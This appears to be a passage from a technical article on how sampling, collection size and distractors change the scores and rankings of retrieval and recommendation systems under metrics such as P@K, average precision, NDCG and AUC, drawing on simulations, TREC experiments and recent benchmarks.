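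Sampling noise contributes little to this reversal. Li and colleagues calculate that with 30,000 users, the chance of sampled recall differing from its expected value by 0.01 or more is at most 0.5%. The gap between 0.20 and 0.97 would therefore appear in practically every run. Sampling more items helps. The two recommenders tie at about 250 sampled items, and at 500 items, B's sampled recall is below 0.001.

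Changing the size of the evaluation set can also reverse the order of two systems under average precision, which has no cutoff. In an example from Rendle, three recommenders, here called X, Y and Z, each rank 10,000 items for five queries, with one relevant item per query. The sampled values are averages over 1,000 repetitions.

| Recommender | True ranks of the relevant items | Exact AP | AP with 99 sampled items | Exact AUC |
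|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 | 0.990 |
| Y | 40, 40, 8,437, 9,266, 4,482 | 0.010 | 0.336 | 0.555 |
| Z | 212, 2, 743, 5,342, 1,548 | 0.101 | 0.325 | 0.843 |

Z has by far the best exact AP, because of its one item at rank 2, but the worst sampled AP, because sampling removes most of that item's advantage. Exact AP is 0.5 for an item at rank 2 and 0.01 for an item at rank 100, a ratio of 50. With 99 sampled items, the rank-100 item ranks first in 37% of samples, and its expected AP is 0.64. The rank-2 item has an expected AP close to 1, so the ratio falls to 1.6.

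The order also depends on the number of sampled items. With fewer than 50 it is X, Z, Y. At about 200 it is X, Y, Z, and at about 500 it is Z, X, Y. Recall at 10 does even worse in this example, and Rendle finds that it needs about 5,000 sampled items, half the catalogue, to be reliable. Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, attribute the changes to a bias that depends on both the recommender and the sample size. If the bias were the same for every recommender, it would cancel out in the comparison.

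### With one sampled item, every metric becomes AUC

The extreme case is a sample of one irrelevant item. The relevant item's sampled rank is then either 1, with probability 1 − q, or 2, with probability q. The expected value of any metric is

**E[M] = (1 − q)·M(1) + q·M(2) = M(2) + (M(1) − M(2))·(1 − q)**

Since 1 − q is the exact AUC for the query, the expected sampled metric is a linear function of AUC. The constants M(1) and M(2) are the same for every query and system, so the relationship also holds for averages over queries. Any metric that gives rank 1 a higher value than rank 2, such as P@1, AP or NDCG, will therefore order systems by AUC. Recall at K and P@K give every system the same score when K is 2 or more, because the relevant item is always among the first two.

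In the example with 10,001 items, A's AUC is 0.60 and B's is 0.95. With one sampled item, A's expected AP is 0.80 and B's is 0.975. But on exact AP, the metric the evaluator meant to use, A scores 0.040 and B scores 0.002, so A's score is 20 times B's.

The change toward AUC is gradual. In the general formula for E[M], the expected metric is a polynomial in q of degree at most m, so with m = 1 it is a straight line. Larger samples allow more curvature, but m must be very large to reproduce a sharp drop between ranks 10 and 11 in a catalogue of thousands. In Krichene and Rendle's plots, AP, NDCG and recall all flatten toward a line as the sample shrinks, and they still differ visibly from the exact metrics at 1,000 sampled items out of 10,000.

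This also explains why AUC passes Rendle's consistency test and recall fails it. AUC is linear in rank, so sampling leaves its expected value unchanged. Exact recall at 10 is 0 for both rank 11 and rank 5,001, but with 100 sampled items the expected values are about 1 and about 0. Two systems that tie on the exact metric can therefore be far apart on the sampled one, and a small change to one system can then make the two metrics order the systems differently.

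### When all sizes agree

Consistency requires the right order for every possible pair of systems, so a metric that isn't consistent may still order many pairs correctly at all sample sizes. Li and colleagues prove that if one system's exact recall at K is at least as high as another's for every K from 1 to n, its expected sampled recall is also at least as high, at every cutoff and for every sample size.

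The proof sorts each system's ranks from best to worst and pairs the users in that order. If the first system's recall is at least as high as the second's at every cutoff, its rank in each pair is at least as good. A better true rank means a smaller q, which never lowers the probability of reaching the sampled top K. The first system's probability is therefore at least as high in every pair, and so is its average.

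Li and colleagues leave open whether AP and NDCG share the properties they found for recall. This part of the argument also applies to both metrics, because it assumes only that a metric's value never increases as the rank gets worse.

The condition fails in the example with 10,001 items. A has higher exact recall at cutoffs from 5 to 500, and B has higher exact recall from 501 to 5,000. A therefore has higher recall at a cutoff of 10 on the full catalogue. With 100 sampled items, a cutoff of 10 corresponds to about 950 on the full catalogue, where B has higher recall.

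A similar condition covers queries with many relevant items and collections that grow. Suppose the first system's ROC curve is never below the second's, so that at any fallout (the share of irrelevant items retrieved) its recall (the share of relevant items retrieved) is at least as high. One can then imagine that both systems rank the irrelevant items in the same order and that the first places each relevant item at least as high among them as the second does. The first system's top K must therefore contain at least as many relevant items. This holds for any n, K and prevalence, so uniform growth, distractors and sampling the irrelevant items cannot reverse the expected order.

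For averages, the condition has to hold on every query. Otherwise the averages may cross, as described earlier. A higher AUC (area under the ROC curve) does not guarantee that the condition holds. In the normal example, B has an AUC of 0.98 and A has an AUC of 0.92, but their ROC curves cross at a score of 3.25, and A is better in the larger collections.

When each query has one relevant item, AP and NDCG without a cutoff need only a weaker condition. Both metrics drop more when the relevant item moves from rank 1 to rank 2 than when it moves from rank 2 to rank 3, and the drops keep shrinking further down. It is therefore enough that the area under the first system's exact recall curve, from the top down to any rank, is at least as large as the area under the second's. If the curves cross only once and the first system leads at the top, this condition holds exactly when its AUC is at least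 as high as the second's. A higher AUC then keeps the first system ahead at every sample size.

When two systems' recall curves cross more than once, comparing the systems at only the smallest and largest sample sizes can miss a reversal in between. In Rendle's example, Z beats Y on exact AP, so it wins with the full catalogue, and on AUC, so it also wins with a single sampled item. Their recall curves cross twice: Z leads from rank 2 to rank 39, Y leads from 40 to 211, and Z leads again from 743. With 99 sampled items, the expected AP depends heavily on the ranks where Y leads, and Y beats Z by 0.336 to 0.325.

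These conditions concern the exact recall curves, and an evaluator who has only sampled ranks cannot estimate the top of those curves accurately. With 100 sampled items from a catalogue of 10,001, even sampled recall at 1 corresponds to exact recall at about 50. Two systems could therefore swap places several times within the top 50 with little effect on the sampled results. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) similarly reports that, with basic sampling, even the best estimators of the exact metrics are inaccurate when K is small.

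## Simulation: how other ranking metrics respond to size

Metrics other than P@K also change with the size of the collection, but not all in the same direction. Robertson simulated this with one system and one query. He drew scores for 12.8 million irrelevant items from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, and scores for 128 relevant items from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so one item in 100,000 was relevant. He then took 10,000 samples of this collection at each sampling rate, from 1/2 down to 1/32. The number of relevant items shrank in proportion, to four in the smallest samples.

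| Share of the collection | Relevant items | P@10 | Precision at a fixed relative depth | AP | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 128 | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.138 | 0.639 |
| 1/2 | 64 | 0.362 | 0.152 | 0.143 | 0.602 |
| 1/4 | 32 | 0.322 | 0.152 | 0.156 | 0.572 |
| 1/8 | 16 | 0.258 | 0.152 | 0.175 | 0.541 |
| 1/16 | 8 | 0.213 | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.514 |
| 1/32 | 4 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.238 | 0.490 |

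The first row comes from a single draw of scores, so a P@10 of 0.400 means that four of the first ten items happened to be relevant. The other rows are averages over 10,000 samples, and their noise is negligible. The metrics changed in the same directions when Robertson replaced the two distributions with normal ones.

P@10 falls by more than half, as the score-distribution model predicts, because the top ten items make up a larger share of a smaller collection. P@10 has already dropped to 0.258 in the third-to-last row, and the ceiling on P@10 applies only in the last two rows.

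### Scaling the cutoff with the collection

Robertson's remedy is to fix the relative depth instead of the cutoff. In the fourth column, the cutoff shrinks with the collection, from 320 on all 12.8 million items to 10 on the smallest samples of about 400,000. Precision stays at 0.15, but its standard deviation between samples rises from 0.016 at a sampling rate of 1/2 to 0.092 at 1/32.

If each system's expected score is the same at every size, changing the size cannot systematically reverse the ranking of any two systems. Precision at a fixed relative depth comes very close to meeting this condition in the simulation, but it measures precision at a much deeper cutoff than the one most users care about. The smallest samples cannot be used to predict P@10 on all 12.8 million items, because the matching rank in those samples would be 0.31 and a cutoff must be at least 1.

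### Why average precision rises in small samples

AP averages precision only at the ranks of the relevant items. Precision peaks at those ranks because it jumps when a relevant item appears and then declines through the irrelevant items that follow. Most of these jumps are tiny when there are hundreds of relevant items, but they are large when there are only four.

Robertson isolated this effect by measuring precision at 50% recall in two ways. First he applied the score threshold that gives 50% recall in the full collection to every sample, and precision stayed between 0.112 and 0.116. Then he measured precision at the rank where each sample reached 50% recall, as evaluators normally do. That rank always holds a relevant item, and precision rose from 0.116 in the full collection to 0.274 in the smallest samples.

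The AP of a random shuffle has the same bias. If 100 of 10,000 items are relevant, the expected AP is 0.011, close to the prevalence of 0.010. If one of 100 items is relevant, the prevalence is the same but the expected AP is 0.052. With only one relevant item, AP is 1 when that item lands first and 0.5 when it lands second, and these lucky cases raise the average.

The bias may differ between systems, so AP can still reverse the order of two with close scores. AP is also very noisy on small samples. At a sampling rate of 1/32, its standard deviation is 0.173, more than the full-collection value of 0.138.

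### Which metrics estimate a fixed quantity

Robertson treats the collection as a random sample from an unlimited population of items, and sorts metrics by whether they estimate some property of that population. Metrics that do will settle on a sensible value as the collection grows.

| Metric | Estimates a population property? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Yes | It is a probability about random pairs, whatever the number of items |
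| AP | Yes, but too high when relevant items are few | It is the chance that an item is relevant, given that it scores at least as high as a random relevant item |
| Precision at a fixed relative depth | Yes | It is precision above a fixed score |
| P@K | No | The score threshold keeps rising, and precision usually tends to 1 |
| Success at K (whether the first K items include a relevant one) | No | It tends to 1 |
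| NDCG cut off at K | No | It tends to 1 |
| AP cut off at K | No | It tends to 0, because relevant items below rank K add nothing |

Scaling K with the collection makes success at K tend to 1 even faster. The entry for truncated AP applies when the evaluator divides by R, the number of relevant items. Under Rendle's definition, which divides by the smaller of R and K, truncated AP would tend to 1 wherever P@K does.

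AUC is the most stable metric in the table, but Robertson considers it a poor measure of search quality because it gives no extra weight to the top of the list.

NDCG without a cutoff is harder to classify because its discount depends on the rank number itself, and Robertson could not see what the equivalent would be in an unlimited population. In his simulation, NDCG seemed to approach 1 as size increased, but he had not proved that it does.

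### NDCG in very large collections

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) proved in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* that NDCG with the usual logarithmic discount tends to 1 for every system as the collection grows by random draws from a fixed population. This includes a system that ranks all the relevant items last.

This happens because the discount flattens out as rank increases. A relevant item at rank 1,000 that a perfect ordering would have put at rank 10 gets 35% of the credit it could have had. If both ranks grow a hundredfold, to 100,000 and 1,000, it gets 60%. The convergence is slow, however. If 1% of items are relevant, the worst possible ordering has an NDCG of 0.36 on 10,000 items, 0.58 on a million and 0.73 on a billion. A random shuffle gets 0.41, 0.63 and 0.76. An NDCG of 0.63 could therefore be respectable on 10,000 items but no better than chance on a million.

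NDCG can order two systems even when their scores converge to the same limit. Wang and colleagues call two systems consistently distinguishable if, from some size onward, the same one scores higher at every size, with a probability of failure that shrinks faster than any power of the size. They prove that, under a mild smoothness condition, NDCG consistently distinguishes any two systems unless both have the same probability of relevance at almost every relative depth. This works because the gap between the systems' scores shrinks only as a power of 1/log n, while the random noise shrinks as a power of 1/n, so the gap eventually exceeds the noise.

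The proof also indicates that the winner is normally the system whose relevant items have the smaller geometric mean depth, because the leading term of the gap depends on the average logarithm of their relative depth. In the earlier normal example, this mean is about 2.2% for system A and 1.0% for system B, so B wins in the limit. With 100,000 items, B already leads on NDCG without a cutoff, by roughly 0.87 to 0.81, although A leads on P@10 by 0.93 to 0.67. NDCG without a cutoff gives much more weight than P@10 to relevant items far down the list, where B does better.

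The theorem's guarantee holds from some size onward, but the theorem does not specify that size. Terms in 1/log n shrink so slowly that the next term, in 1/(log n)², can still determine the order at ordinary sizes. Two systems may therefore switch order under NDCG as well.

Changing the discount or the cutoff changes the limit. In the table, r is the rank, and relevance is either yes or no.

| Discount and cutoff | Limit as the collection grows | Distinguishes systems? |
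|---|---|---|
| 1/log(1 + r), no cutoff | 1 for every system | Yes |
| 1/r^β with β between 0 and 1, no cutoff | Usually differs between systems | Yes, if the limits differ or some extra conditions hold |
| 1/r, no cutoff | Probability of relevance at the very top | Unknown |
| 1/r^(1+ε) or faster, no cutoff | None | No |
| 1/log(1 + r), K fixed | None | No |
| 1/log(1 + r), K grows more slowly than n | Probability of relevance at the very top | Unknown |
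| 1/log(1 + r), K a fixed share of n | Precision at that relative depth, or recall if the share exceeds the prevalence | Yes |

NDCG with a power discount (second row) does estimate a property of the population, which resolves Robertson's doubt. With β = 1/2 and 1% of items relevant, its value tends to 0.1 for a random shuffle and to 1 for a perfect ordering. When the cutoff is a fixed share of the collection (last row), the logarithmic discount loses its effect in the limit, and NDCG becomes plain precision or recall at a fixed relative depth, as in Robertson's remedy.

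Discounts that fall faster than 1/r add up to a finite total, so the first few ranks carry most of the weight however long the list grows, and luck at those ranks never averages out. A fixed cutoff has the same effect. Robertson's conclusion that truncated NDCG tends to 1 rests on a different assumption. Wang and colleagues assume that even the best-scoring items have some minimum chance of being irrelevant, while in Robertson's reasoning that chance disappears at the top. The negative result from Wang and colleagues also concerns a single growing list, so an evaluator using a fixed K can still average out the luck by adding queries.

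Wang and colleagues checked the theory on search-engine logs for 40 popular queries with 5,000 clicked documents each. They labelled documents by their number of clicks and added them in order of age to simulate a growing collection. Two trained ranking models and a random scorer all converged on similar values of standard NDCG, but the differences were clear in an enlarged plot. With a discount of 1/r^(1/2), or with a cutoff at a fifth of the collection, the curves were far apart. With a discount of 2^(−r), the scores kept fluctuating, and the random scorer sometimes scored as well as the trained models. Distinguishing a trained model from a random scorer is an easy test for a metric.

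### Adjusting scores for chance

If a metric's level changes with size, researchers can measure how far a score exceeds that of a random shuffle. They developed this idea for knowledge graphs, databases of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". In link prediction, a system receives an incomplete fact and ranks all the entities that might complete it. In entity alignment, it searches a second graph for the entry that describes the same thing as an entry in the first. Both fields report hits at K, the share of test cases whose correct answer is among the first K. With one correct answer per case, this equals recall at K, or K times P@K.

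In *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction Methods*, Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020) found that the usual test for entity alignment is easier when the test set is smaller, because the only candidates are entities in the test set. Some earlier studies had moved data from the test set to the training set in steps, seen scores improve, and credited the extra training. When Berrendorf and colleagues tested one unchanged model on larger test sets, its mean rank rose almost in proportion to the size of the set and its hits at 1 got worse.

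Their adjusted mean rank index stayed almost flat. A random shuffle of n candidates has a mean rank of (n + 1)/2, and the index compares the system's mean rank with this value:

**Adjusted index = 1 − (mean rank − 1) / (expected mean rank − 1)**

The index is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for a random one. When every test case has n candidates, the formula reduces to 2 × AUC − 1, which explains its stability. Models with more training data scored higher on this index, so the earlier studies were right that training helped, but their scores overstated the gain.

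*A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) extended the adjustment to other metrics. The adjusted score is the metric minus its expected value under random ranking, divided by the distance from that expected value to the metric's maximum. For hits at K, the expected value is K/n. Dividing instead by the standard deviation under random ranking gives a z-score.

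The adjustment changed some comparisons between datasets. By mean reciprocal rank, the model TuckER appeared to do better on a dataset of 14 entities than on one of 40,559, but after adjustment it did better on the large one. Chance explains much of the difference, since a random shuffle has an expected reciprocal rank of about 0.23 with 14 candidates and about 0.0003 with 40,559.

These adjustments cannot correct a reversal. Hoyt and colleagues note that each one multiplies the metric by one constant and adds another, both of which depend on the ranking task and not on the system's predictions. For metrics where higher is better, the multiplier is positive, so the system with the higher score before the adjustment still has it afterwards.

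In the earlier example with 10,001 items, adjusting for chance doesn't change which recommender wins on either the full catalogue or the sampled lists. Chance recall at 10 is 0.001 on the full catalogue and 0.099 on the lists with 100 sampled items. After adjustment, A scores 0.20 and B scores −0.001 on the full catalogue, while B scores 0.97 and A scores 0.11 on the sampled lists.

### Averaging over queries with different prevalence

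Rescaling each query's scores separately before averaging can change the order of systems. Precision and recall can therefore rank systems differently on average, even though they order them the same way on every query. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) reports a Kendall's tau of only 0.86 between the two averaged rankings on TREC data.

Ferrante and colleagues conclude that many routine averages in information retrieval are suspect. They argue from measurement theory, which allows averaging only on an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, where equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. They also require the scale's possible values to be evenly spaced, and the possible values of reciprocal rank, AP and NDCG are not.

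In one of their examples, system A finds its first relevant item at rank 1 on one query and rank 4 on another, while system B finds it at rank 2 on both. A has the better mean reciprocal rank, 0.625 to 0.5, but B has the better mean rank, 2 to 2.5. The winner on the same results therefore depends on whether the evaluator averages the ranks or their reciprocals.

Their second objection is that R varies between queries. Recall can be 0 or 1 on a query with one relevant item, and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 on a query with three. They regard these as different scales, and compare averaging them to averaging the weights of objects on different planets. Both objections mostly don't apply to P@K, because it moves in steps of 1/K on every query, although a small R still limits its maximum.

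They propose replacing each score with its position in the list of all possible scores, so that the values are evenly spaced. On several TREC collections, this changed an average of 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, rejects the requirement that a metric's scores be evenly spaced. He compares metrics to a university's pay scale, on which four ranks of professor earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordered categories and the steps between salaries are uneven, but the average salary is meaningful because the university actually pays those amounts. A metric likewise scores each list of results by its value to the user. If the scores reflect that value correctly, their average is meaningful too.

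On this view, reciprocal rank should be judged by whether it matches what users want. It treats the drop from rank 1 to rank 2 as equal to the drop from rank 2 to finding nothing, which might be correct for impatient users who need one answer. Evenly spaced scores would make the drop from rank 99 to rank 100 as large as the drop from rank 1 to rank 2, which Moffat finds implausible. He also thinks the transformed scores measure something different, so changed decisions do not show that the original ones were wrong. He sees no problem of mismatched scales when R differs, because every score is a point on the same number line. He has a separate objection to metrics that divide by R, because users do not know how many relevant items exist.

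*Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) argues that Moffat misunderstands interval scales and ignores the central issue, which is whether a conclusion still holds after a legitimate change of scale. The dispute continued with *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023), which defends reciprocal rank. Giner's *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (2023) proposed a way to classify metrics by their scale properties.

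Moffat has the stronger argument about averages on one fixed collection, provided that someone has checked the metric against users' preferences, but his argument does not cover extrapolation to a collection of another size. Even if AP measures a list's value to its user exactly, its average over a small collection may be a poor guide to its average over a large one.

Robertson's simulations show how differences in prevalence add to this problem. When he kept 3.2 million irrelevant items and cut the relevant ones from 128 to 4, without changing the score distributions, AP fell from 0.304 to 0.063. An average over queries therefore mixes differences in prevalence with differences in how well the system ranks. Uniform subsampling distorts this average because it inflates AP most on queries with few relevant items. In the first simulation, halving the collection raised AP by 0.005 when the number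 of relevant items went from 128 to 64, and by 0.037 when it went from 8 to 4. If two systems do well on different queries, this uneven inflation can change which has the higher average.

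## Experiments that shrink or enlarge the document collection

The 1997 TREC experiment, in which every group's precision rose with collection size, also changed the order of the groups. Seven groups ran the same 50 queries on 7.5 million documents and on a 10% sample of them, and assessors judged the first 20 results from each run. Hawking and colleagues give these scores:

| Group | P@20 on the sample | P@20 on the full collection | Increase | Rank on the sample | Rank on the full collection |
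|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterloo | 0.498 | 0.643 | 29% | 1 | 1 |
| UMass | 0.387 | 0.505 | 31% | 2 | 5 |
| ANU | 0.356 | 0.509 | 43% | 3 | 4 |
| AT&T | 0.348 | 0.530 | 52% | 4 | 2 |
| City | 0.320 | 0.515 | 61% | 5 | 3 |
| IBMg | 0.275 | 0.361 | 31% | 6 | 6 |
| IBMs | 0.271 | 0.348 | 28% | 7 | 7 |

The University of Massachusetts (UMass) fell from second place to fifth. The Australian National University (ANU), AT&T and City University all overtook it, and AT&T and City also overtook ANU. These 5 reversals among 21 pairs give a Kendall's tau of 0.52.

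The four groups that changed places had nearly equal scores on the full collection. With 50 queries and 20 results for each, a P@20 of 0.530 means that 530 of the 1,000 results were relevant. AT&T and UMass differed by only 25 relevant documents, and ANU and UMass by 4. On the sample, UMass had led City by 67.

If the gap between two systems has a standard deviation of 0.2 across queries, the standard error of the average gap over 50 queries is 0.028. Every gap among the four systems on the full collection is smaller than that, while UMass's lead over City on the sample is more than twice the standard error. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that UMass lost a lead, but weak evidence that it ended up worse than the other three.

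Among these four groups, those with lower scores on the sample gained more. Precision curves of different shapes could produce this pattern, but so could luck, because a group that did well due to the particular documents drawn would tend to lose its advantage on the full collection. The organisers drew only one sample, so their data cannot separate the two explanations.

Some systems also worked differently at the two sizes. City ran a first search, assumed that the top-ranked documents were relevant, and added words from them to its queries. This assumption is correct more often when precision is higher, so City may have had better queries on the full collection, which could explain part of its 61% gain. ANU used only the 15 query words that occurred in the fewest documents, and these words could differ between the two sizes. The theory of crossing precision curves assumes that a system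 scores each document the same way whatever the size of the collection.

One of the two IBM teams, IBMg, had data-handling problems and indexed only 17.8 of the 20 gigabytes. This may have lowered its score on the full collection, but the team was not involved in any of the five reversals.

Hawking and colleagues warn against comparing the groups closely, because the groups prepared their queries differently. Waterloo's staff wrote queries by hand, while the other groups generated them automatically. This makes it hard to say which search method was best. It matters less for whether the groups' ranking depends on collection size, since each group used the same general approach on both collections.

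### Was the sample representative?

The organisers took every tenth compressed file and then removed a few by hand, which kept the mix of sources roughly the same. Postings from USENET, an early network of discussion groups, made up 59% of the collection but only 19% of the relevant documents that the assessors found, so a sample with fewer postings would probably have contained a higher proportion of relevant documents.

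Shrinking a collection to a single source is especially risky. *Differences in Effectiveness Across Sub-collections* (Sanderson, Turpin and colleagues) reports that the relative performance of systems on one part of a collection may have little or no similarity to their relative performance on another. Two parts of equal size can therefore rank systems differently, so an experiment on size has to keep the mix of documents constant.

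Hawking and colleagues checked the sample by measuring what share of the documents retrieved from the full collection also belonged to it. The share was 9.5%, statistically consistent with the sample's 10% share of all documents. This rules out a large bias in how often systems retrieved the sampled documents, but it does not test whether the sample favoured one system over another.

Hawking and Robertson later examined the explanations for the rise in precision. According to *The Very Large Collection and Web Tracks* (Hawking and Craswell, 2004), they found that a signal-detection model described the observations well once it allowed for discreteness, since a sample contains a whole number of relevant documents, and often a small one. Signal detection is also the approach behind the score-distribution model, so the result supports that theory's account of why scores rise, but it does not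 establish why UMass fell behind.

Hawking and Craswell consider it risky to extrapolate from a test collection to a real one more than ten times as large. In the 1997 experiment, the collections differed in size by a factor of ten and about a quarter of the pairs changed order, so rankings by P@20 can change even within that limit.

### A hundred random samples

Türkmen, Kutlu and colleagues (2025), in *GenTREC*, drew 100 random samples of 96,196 documents each, or 18%, from a collection of 528,155 documents used in several earlier TREC evaluations. They ranked ten search systems on each sample and compared each ranking with the one from the full collection, using about 300 queries throughout.

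The systems shared many parts. One was BM25, two were dense retrieval models, and two combined BM25 with a dense model. The other five passed the results of these to a reranker, a slower language model that reorders retrieved documents.

| Metric | Average Kendall's tau | Approximate number of reversed pairs, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| P@10 | 0.23 | 17 |
| Mean AP | 0.78 | 5 |
| R-precision | 0.81 | 4 |
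| P@100 | 0.91 | 2 |

The last column assumes no ties. Ordering the systems at random would reverse about 22 pairs on average, so P@10 on a sample was not much better than chance at predicting P@10 on the full collection.

An average tau does not show whether these reversals were systematic, with all 100 samples producing much the same wrong order, or whether each sample produced a different one. Comparing the samples with one another would distinguish these cases, but Türkmen and colleagues compare them only with the full collection.

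R-precision's cutoff for each query equals the number of relevant documents, which shrinks along with the collection, so its relative depth stays about the same. Under Robertson's model, this removes most of the systematic effect of collection size and leaves mainly chance. A query has about 74 relevant documents in the full collection and about 14 in a typical sample, so R-precision on a sample uses roughly as many results per query as P@10 and should be similarly noisy. About 4 pairs of systems changed order under R-precision and about 17 under P@10, which suggests that most of the extra reversals under P@10 were systematic. The argument would be weaker if the ten systems were much closer together on P@10 than on R-precision.

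Under the matching rule of Cormack and colleagues, P@10 on one of these samples corresponds to precision at a cutoff of about 59 on the full collection. To predict P@10 on the full collection, an evaluator would have to use P@1 on the sample, which is much noisier than P@10.

P@100 also shifted, to a cutoff of about 550, but it kept nearly all the pairs in order, possibly because the reranker affects which documents come first more than which documents appear anywhere in a long list. If so, the systems would keep a similar order at any deep cutoff, but their order at shallow cutoffs would depend more on the exact depth.

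The low ceiling on P@K does not by itself explain the difference. A typical sample has 14 relevant documents per query, so average P@100 cannot exceed about 0.14. That ceiling is much lower than the one for P@10, yet P@100 had the highest tau. When a query has fewer than 100 relevant documents, P@100 still depends on how many of them a system found, so a low ceiling need not change the ranking of systems.

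Türkmen and colleagues mainly study a separate collection of 96,196 documents written by a language model. When they compared its rankings with those from the full TREC collection, tau was 0.78 for mean AP, 0.85 for R-precision, 0.95 for P@100 and 0.23 for P@10. The figures from the random samples need some caution because their values for mean AP and P@10 are identical to these, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

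The low P@10 agreement on the generated documents probably has a different cause. Every system had a P@10 above 0.8 on these documents, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 on the TREC collection, so the scores were too close to the maximum of 1 to distinguish the systems well.

Türkmen and colleagues also tested the effect of distractors by removing 59,804 documents on random topics from the generated collection. The rankings by mean AP, R-precision and P@100 stayed the same. Only the ranking by P@10 changed, and it agreed less well with the TREC rankings afterwards. They explain that the systems rarely retrieved most of these documents.

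### Neural retrievers with more distractors

*FORMBENCH* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) tested how adding distractors affects dense retrieval models. The models had to find passages in US patents on chemical formulations such as coatings, adhesives and drugs. The experiment kept the same 5,459 test queries and included 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the distractors, with three random draws for each percentage. The resulting collections ranged from about 23,000 to 749,000 passages, and the full collection had about 997,000.

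Their main metric was NDCG over the first ten results, with one relevant passage per query. Like P@10, it has a fixed cutoff, so a query scores zero if its relevant passage drops to rank 11.

The table lists the six models for which Venugopal and colleagues give exact scores at both ends of the range. "Fine-tuned" models received extra training on patent queries.

| Model | NDCG with 1% of the distractors | NDCG with all the distractors |
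|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, fine-tuned | 0.746 | 0.484 |
| Nomic, fine-tuned | 0.718 | 0.436 |
| Voyage-4-large | 0.538 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3 | 0.518 | 0.265 |
| OpenAI-3-large | 0.497 | 0.213 |
| Voyage-3.5 | 0.341 | 0.053 |

Every score fell, as expected when a collection gains only distractors. Two of the 15 pairs of models changed order. Voyage-4-large was ahead of Qwen3 and OpenAI-3-large in the small collection but behind both in the large one. The fine-tuned models stayed in front, and the best of all six models was the same at both sizes, but the best of the four models without fine-tuning changed.

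Chance is unlikely to explain the change in ranking. Even if the gap between two models varied from query to query with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average gap over 5,459 queries would be about 0.007. Voyage-4-large led OpenAI-3-large by 0.041 in the small collection and trailed it by 0.030 in the large one. Its lead over Qwen3 in the small collection was only 0.020, but that is still about three standard errors.

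Results on the full collection hint at these reversals. A cutoff of 10 among 23,000 passages covers about the same share of the collection as a cutoff of 400 among 997,000. The deepest cutoff Venugopal and colleagues report is 100, where Voyage-4-large has the highest recall of the three (0.592), followed by Qwen3 (0.581) and OpenAI-3-large (0.568). This is the same order as in the small collection. Voyage-4-large places the right passage in the first 100 slightly more often than its rivals but near the top less often, so the advantage it has with few distractors disappears when there are many.

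Model rankings depend on the kind of distractor as well as the number. Venugopal and colleagues built a second collection of about 994,000 passages, with distractors from the same branch of chemistry as the relevant passages. Among random distractors, the standard Nomic model had scored 0.166 and OpenAI-3-large 0.213. Among these more similar ones, the Nomic model scored 0.148 and OpenAI-3-large 0.009. The Nomic model also overtook Voyage-4-large and a smaller OpenAI model.

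OpenAI-3-large's recall at 100 collapsed from 0.568 to 0.045, while Nomic's fell only from 0.426 to 0.408. Venugopal and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model recognising formulation chemistry in general but failing to distinguish passages within it. They also reproduced published scores for the same OpenAI model on another chemistry dataset to within 0.005, which suggests their scoring code is correct. But so large a difference between two models is unusual, so a fault in how they processed this collection would still be worth ruling out.

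### A web corpus nearly a hundred times larger

In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), enlarging the document collection helped one system and hurt two others. The paper introduces a test for search agents, which are language models that answer hard questions by running their own searches. The test has 830 questions and 100,195 web documents. Annotators verified the documents that contain the evidence for each answer. The researchers then collected misleading documents by splitting the questions into simpler ones and searching Google for those.

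One paper tested whether 100,195 documents were enough by adding general web pages from an educational collection, for a total of 9,771,311 documents. The paper describes the enlarged collection as roughly ten times larger, but its own counts give a factor of 97.5.

| Retriever | NDCG over the first ten, original | NDCG over the first ten, enlarged | Recall at 5, original | Recall at 5, enlarged |
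|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.203 | 0.164 | 0.145 | 0.116 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 0.168 | 0.118 | 0.122 | 0.086 |
| BM25 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.022 |

The two neural models score each document independently, so adding documents could only worsen their results. BM25's scores depend on the rest of the collection, and its NDCG almost doubled, though it remained very low. This gain was far larger than the one Lionis and colleagues had measured. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger corpus gave BM25 better estimates of how rare each word is. The original corpus consisted largely of pages found by searching for parts of the questions, so words from the questions were presumably far more common in it than on the web as a whole. Adding ordinary pages would have made these words rarer and so given them more weight.

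The order of the three retrievers did not change, but this was an easy test. There were only three pairs to compare, and on the original corpus Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored nearly 13 times as high as BM25. On the smaller corpus, BM25's score doubled and Qwen3-Embedding-8B's fell by a fifth, which still left a ratio of more than 5. The experiment supports using the smaller corpus to separate very different retrievers, but it provides little evidence about retrievers with similar scores.

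Two of the search agents changed places. With BM25 as the search tool, Search-R1 answered 3.86% of the questions correctly on the original corpus and Qwen3-32B answered 3.49%. On the enlarged corpus, Qwen3-32B led 5.42% to 4.72%. These leads amount to about 3 and 6 of the 830 questions, small enough to be noise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the larger corpus would not lead to different rankings of retrievers or agents. This is correct for the retrievers, but it holds for the agents only if these small differences are treated as ties.

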